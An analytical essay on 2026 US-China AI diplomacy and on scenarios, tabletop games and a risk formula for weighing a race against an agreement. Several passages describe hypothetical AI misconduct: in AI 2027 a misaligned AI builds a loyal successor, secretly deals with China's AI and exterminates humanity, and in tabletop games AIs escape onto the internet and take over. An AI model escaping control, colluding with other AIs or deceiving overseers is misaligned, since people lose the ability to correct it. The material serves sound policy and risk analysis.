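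Talks resumed under Trump. After he and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first written commitments on AI between the two governments since 2024. The American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two steps but calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". The Chinese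 list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Since the American government uses the term for nearly all AI, its use does not mean that the two countries have started talks specifically about ASI.

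Trump made clear that the steps were not a slowdown. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That lead is about twice the seven months that Epoch AI measured. Trump added that a leader should not open its technology to others. This resembles the attitude that Baruch's critics in Moscow saw in the United States, and it would make any inspection of American data centers hard to arrange.

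The incident channel was largely undefined at first. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no start date and that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

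### The November understanding on military decisions

Bessent gave the dialogue a more specific purpose in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They also met Russian president Vladimir Putin that day, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but the declaration does not mention AI.

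The best-known result of Shenzhen did not appear in any published text. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

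A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but under a rule that covers only major operations, a general could approve an attack once and leave thousands of decisions to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises this question of scope and adds that China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

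| Step | In published texts | Only in officials' remarks | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | Nothing of substance | Rules for AI that advises or gives warnings |
| AI or SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Exchange of methods for testing models | An agenda and any goal of setting limits |
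| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreement to establish it | Quick warnings of serious incidents | A start date, staff and a definition of "incident" |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | China's general line that AI should stay under human control | A human role in military decisions, or in major operations | A joint text and a definition of "major" |

None of the four steps limits the development of AI, gives inspectors access to anything or sets a penalty for breaking a promise.

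American officials presented the understanding as compatible with a race. Asked how the two fit together, Bessent said they were "two very different" matters and that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He argued that strong American laboratories are the best defense because any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The July attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face is a clear exception.

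Trump sounded somewhat more open to rules after Shenzhen than he had in September. He said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". In September he claimed China wanted to leave AI alone, and in November he claimed it wanted regulation. Beijing's published texts confirm neither claim, so his remarks are weak evidence of what China would sign.

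By early December, neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue, although the September texts promised one for November. Trump and Xi may have counted their conversation in Shenzhen as that session. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit near Miami.

### Whether confidence-building steps lower risk

War on the Rocks describes the 2026 steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals understand each other without limiting their weapons. The best-known example is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading its actions. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships.

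AI creates new chances for such misreadings. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between China and the United States in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. One Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China worries that an AI malfunction could be mistaken for a deliberate attack.

A warning can help in that case, but only if both sides use the channel reliably. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally damages a Chinese power company's network, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance it was deliberate. Suppose Washington would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents, and after 20 percent of deliberate attacks to disguise them as accidents. Beijing's estimate should then fall to about 10 percent if a warning arrives and rise to about 63 percent if none does. Failing to use an existing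 channel can therefore make an accident look more like an attack than if there were no channel. The American government would usually have to learn of the accident from a private company first, so it would need a domestic rule requiring companies to report quickly.

China has also refused to use communication channels during disputes. It suspended talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which covers encounters between ships and aircraft, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023 its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless model their proposal on the maritime agreement, because its regular meetings on a narrow subject have continued for decades despite interruptions.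 They want technical staff and companies to take part, and propose that the two sides agree on definitions, notify each other of incidents and review them afterward. Brookings (2026) says that unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese experts have also continued through bad periods because both sides had an interest in them, even though there was little trust.

A hotline mainly reduces the chance of a war that neither side wants, which is worth the small cost of some staff and a secure line. Such measures do little about the other dangers of a race. A hotline does not give a company more time to test a model, and it does not stop a dictator from using one. It also would not reassure a government that correctly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

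It is harder to tell from history whether such steps lead to limits. The hotline agreement of June 1963 came less than two months before a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and the rules for ships came in the same week as the first missile limits. But the same leaders wanted both, so the smaller agreements may not have caused the larger ones. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 is a better case. Countries in Europe agreed to let each other inspect their military exercises, with no right to refuse, and a year later the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections in the missile treaty. Gorbachev backed both decisions, but by the second his officers had at least begun to get used to foreign inspectors.

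On that evidence, the most useful part of the new dialogue would be the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to tell whether a model can deceive its testers or improve itself, their governments could base a limit on those tests. Misuse by non-state actors is an easier subject. The security center at Tsinghua University (CISS) calls it perhaps the most promising place to start, and suggests starting with the misuse of AI for hacking and biological weapons. But both governments can work on misuse without restraining themselves, so they could make progress for years without getting closer to slowing the race.

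War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Fixed dates and specific tasks would make that less likely. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House agreed on deadlines with the American companies that had signed its Accord, including an end-of-month deadline for outside auditors. Washington and Beijing have not announced a comparable timetable for their talks.

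## Scenarios, games and calculations that compare both courses

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not yet produced any limits, so they offer no evidence on whether limits would make catastrophe less likely. A few groups have tried to anticipate how racing would compare with an agreement by writing detailed scenarios or having people play the governments in a simulated crisis. Their findings depend heavily on their assumptions about alignment and how governments behave.

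### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows one story until late 2027 and then gives it two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to do most of its research, and a Chinese rival that stole one of its models is only months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

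In the race ending, the committee carries on because China is so close behind. The system builds a successor that is loyal to it, and officials come to depend on the successor. The successor then makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and humans mistake the deal for a peace treaty. In 2030 the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and trains replacements whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives OpenBrain its American competitors' computing power, so that it stays ahead of China. OpenBrain's superintelligence turns out to be aligned, and the few people on the committee gain enormous power over everyone else.

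*AI 2027* has no ending in which China and the United States agree to slow down before someone builds ASI. In the slowdown ending, the United States slows down alone, within its lead over China, and the two countries bargain seriously only once both have superintelligence. The scenario therefore compares a reckless race with a more careful one, and is little help in judging an agreement.

The better ending also depends on alignment research succeeding within months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that three months would be nowhere near enough and that the work would probably take more than a year. On that view, the slowdown ending was lucky, and the same decision could easily have led to the other ending.

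### Five plans for one president

*AI 2040* does include agreements. Around 2028, an American president can choose among five plans, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours.

| Plan | American AI development | Dealings with China |
|---|---|---|
| D ("default") | Companies automate their research as fast as they can | Race |
| C ("burn the lead") | Regulation slows companies by a few months at most | Race, but stay ahead |
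| B | As in C | Race, and hold China back, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | Slow, public development | Verified deal |
| S ("shut it all down") | Development stops | Deal to stop |

The president may also try to negotiate under plans B, C and D. In the team's short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. This is a plausible way for talks to fail, but the writers chose it, and an advocate of racing would probably have had China sign and then cheat.

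Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A goes ahead. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions. These judgments are the closest available to expert estimates for both courses, but they come from one person, who helped write the plan he rates as safer. They also cover somewhat different outcomes, since a race could end in war or tyranny without any loss of control.

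Researchers do not appear to have asked experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe both under a race and under an international agreement. They have asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but an expert who answers 10 percent may be imagining a fierce race or a world in which governments cooperate. Researchers could easily ask each expert for both estimates and for the chance that an agreement would hold.

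The AI Futures Project's comparison also favors Plan A by design. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with some of the writing, America makes only good choices in this scenario, while other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. On the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a host joked that it would be nice if everyone could assume their policies would come to fruition. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario basically did this, but defended it as a way to find out whether a plan would work once someone adopted it. Writing out each step can expose problems that are hard to see in a list of recommendations.

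That is a reasonable way to test Plan A, but a poor way to compare it with Plan D. The two scenarios differ in both the American government's wisdom and its policy, and a wise government might also do better in a race. For example, it could notice a misaligned system earlier or stop its companies from taking the most dangerous shortcuts.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that it omits the option of the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that a president worried enough about superintelligence to make a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Plan A relies on many companies in many countries having comparable AI, so if the reader is right, it might concentrate power far more than its authors intend.

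Kokotajlo has said he might prefer something much closer to Plan S if deals could stay stable for decades. He said he would want something faster than Plan A if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world. His preference for Plan A over a race therefore depends on verification working well, and his preference for it over a full halt depends on agreements not lasting very long.

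### What happens when people play the race

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of presidents, company heads and AI systems. Most games begin a few months before AI automates AI research. Players do what they think their characters would do. A game lasts six or seven turns, which cover about a year.

Kokotajlo says these games usually produce a race between the two countries, another among the American companies, and a power struggle between those companies and the president. By the last turn, superintelligent AIs are transforming the world and could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the companies' chief executives told them to go faster.

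In these games, whether the AIs take over depends largely on whether the person playing them has decided that they are misaligned. The share of games that end in an AI takeover is therefore almost no evidence of how hard alignment is. The games are better evidence of how much control people hand to AI when they are afraid of losing, although reckless choices have no serious consequences for the players.

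Three or four of these games ended in an agreement that nobody had planned. An AI escaped onto the internet, and governments responded by shutting down most of the world's data centers and starting to work out a slower, more open way to develop AI. The United States or China, or both, also kept a small secret project running on smuggled chips, and the escaped AI was still hiding on other people's laptops. Each game ended before the players could find out whether the agreement would hold. Presidents change their minds in other games too, often after a specific accident, but Kokotajlo says they usually do so too late.

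About ten of the games began with both presidents wanting a deal like Plan A, and the players had to negotiate the details. These went much better on average, but about three went badly. In roughly two of the bad games, the players limited compute without making research public. The limits were so tight that safety researchers also got little done, and alignment had hardly advanced after a few years. In one of these, a new American administration then lifted the limits and raced to a superintelligence that took over. In another bad game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

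Even if the ten games were a random sample of possible futures, three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The games also begin after the hardest political step, which is getting both presidents to want a deal. At most they suggest that such a world is safer than one in which neither president wants a deal, and they provide no estimate of how likely that step is.

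In another variant, China's leaders were competent and feared both losing control of AI and American dominance, while the American players behaved much as people expect real American leaders to. China had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and little to offer a country so far ahead. The AIs won easily. This was a single game that started only about nine months before superintelligence, and bolder Chinese players might have done better. But the result fits the models in which the less frightened government decides the outcome for both, and it suggests that Chinese interest in an agreement achieves little if the United States isn't interested.

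### What American advisers recommend

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises cover an earlier stage, when a president is getting advice in a crisis. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. The sessions took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players each. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

The scenario closest to the choice between racing and cooperating is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times and describes in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Intelligence agencies first report that China's Communist Party has begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. A simulated national security adviser leads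 the discussion, and the players recommend what the president should do.

Players who were more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed arriving first would bring a lasting advantage favored more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

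All the players heard the same intelligence reports, so the exercise shows how far their earlier beliefs shaped their advice. A real crisis might divide a president's advisers in the same way and leave little time to settle the argument. But the players advise only one side, and the session ends with a recommendation, so nobody learns whether the advice would have led to war, an agreement or a disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which has the same limitation because its players act as a committee of the National Security Council and recommend an American response.

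*Intelligence Rising*, a separate game, has teams for the US, China and their AI companies, so players can respond to each other's moves. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

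The moderator may have been right, but was making a judgment about China rather than reporting something the players had discovered. A moderator who thought chip controls would weaken China's army might have lowered the odds instead. After 43 games, the facilitators emphasized how destabilizing races are and how much avoiding catastrophe depends on international cooperation. They have watched more of these games than almost anyone, but they also helped decide the outcome of each move.

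A fairer comparison would run the game several times with the same players and starting point, changing only the policy. Moderators with opposing views on China and alignment could judge the same moves separately. If their games still ended in similar ways, the result would depend less on the moderator's opinions.

### How likely an agreement has to be

None of these exercises provides reliable probabilities, but it is possible to work out which probabilities would justify an attempt at an agreement. Let R be the risk of catastrophe from racing, c the risk under an agreement that works, F the risk if a country seeks an agreement and fails, and s the chance that it succeeds. An attempt then carries a total risk of sc + (1 − s)F. If a working agreement is safer than racing and failure is more dangerous than racing, seeking one is the smaller risk when

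s > (F − R) / (F − c).

The percentages used with this formula here are illustrative. Suppose racing carries a 30 percent risk and a working agreement 12 percent. If a failed attempt at agreement raises the risk to 36 percent, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 25 percent. If failure raises the risk to 48 percent, the chance has to be above 50 percent. If failure leaves the risk at 30 percent, any chance of success is enough.

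The threshold depends only on how much risk failure adds compared with how much success removes. In the first case failure adds 6 points and success removes 18, so an agreement is worth seeking even if it is almost three times as likely to fail as to succeed.

Kokotajlo's estimates imply an unusually low threshold for attempting an agreement. If his "more likely than not" means a 55 percent risk from racing, and the risk under a working agreement is 15 percent, then an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success would be worthwhile as long as failure raised the risk to no more than about 59 percent. His team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent. That range includes futures in which Washington never tries, so a serious attempt should have a higher chance of success.

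### Where the two camps disagree

Someone who favors racing might put the risk from racing at 20 percent and the risk under a working agreement at 15 percent, perhaps because China would gain power under it. If they also think a failed attempt at an agreement would raise the risk to 30 percent, the attempt would need a 67 percent chance of success to be no riskier than racing. The other rows of the table each change one belief.

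| Belief | R | c | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 20% | 15% | 30% | 67% |
| Racing is much more dangerous, and failure still adds 10 points | 50% | 15% | 60% | 22% |
| A working agreement is safer | 20% | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Failure adds only 2 points | 20% | 15% | 22% | 29% |

Any one of these changes lowers the threshold below 50 percent. The camps' main disagreement about R is over how quickly developers can learn to align ASI. A person who thinks alignment is very hard should raise R, but should also raise c if the agreement eventually leads to superintelligence and alignment might still fail despite the extra time. With R at 50 percent, F at 60 percent and c at 40 percent, the required chance of success goes back up to 50 percent.

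They also disagree about s, largely because they read Beijing's intentions differently. Someone who gives the talks only a 10 percent chance of success would refuse to try under every set of numbers in the table. Proposing talks is one of the few ways to learn more about s before committing to anything.

The case for an agreement also depends on what kind of race it would replace. Amodei wants the United States to use its lead for safety, which should be less dangerous than an all-out race. If that lowers R from 30 to 22 percent while c stays at 12 and F at 36, the chance of success an agreement needs rises from 25 to 58 percent. A careful American course is therefore much harder for an agreement to improve on than an all-out race, provided that American companies follow it. The AI Futures Project expects that they won't, because it thinks the winner will have only a small lead and won't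 slow down voluntarily.

### Making failure less costly

Washington has more control over F than over Beijing's intentions. Suppose American companies work at half speed during four months of negotiations, and half of China's progress depends on America's. A seven-month American lead then shrinks by one month. If each lost month adds 2 percentage points to a 30 percent risk from racing, F is 32 percent and the talks need only a 10 percent chance of success. If the United States instead stops for 14 months, it loses its whole lead, F rises to 44 percent, and the talks need about a 44 percent chance of success.

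The safety work done in those four months could also reduce the risk. If it lowered F by 3 points, to 29 percent, the United States would be safer than in a race even if the talks failed. Kokotajlo also argues for slowing down at home before talks finish because a company could make a breakthrough while diplomats are still bargaining. A government that had waited for China's signature would then have no limits in place when it most needed them.

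Failed talks usually add less risk than an agreement that collapses after years of growth in computing power. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years, as a warning that governments can abandon an agreement quickly. If 60 percent of failures happen at the negotiating table and leave the risk at 31 percent, and the other 40 percent are later collapses that raise it to 50 percent, F averages 38.6 percent. An attempt then needs about a 32 percent chance of success when R is 30 percent and c is 12 percent. Limits on new data centers could reduce the risk added by a late collapse, and a short domestic slowdown would keep the risk added by failed talks low.

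Keeping export controls during the talks also lowers F, because China catches up less if the talks fail. But the controls may make China less willing to sign. Suppose c is again 12 percent and that, without the controls, F is 48 percent and the talks have a 55 percent chance of success. The total risk is then about 28 percent, slightly better than racing at 30. With the controls, F drops to 36 percent, but if the chance of success falls to 20 percent, the total rises to about 31 percent. The controls lower the total only if the talks keep at least a 33 percent chance of success.

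The United States could also offer to loosen the controls in stages, as China let inspectors in and declared its chips. That would give China a reason to sign, and the United States would give up little of its lead before it had evidence that China was complying.
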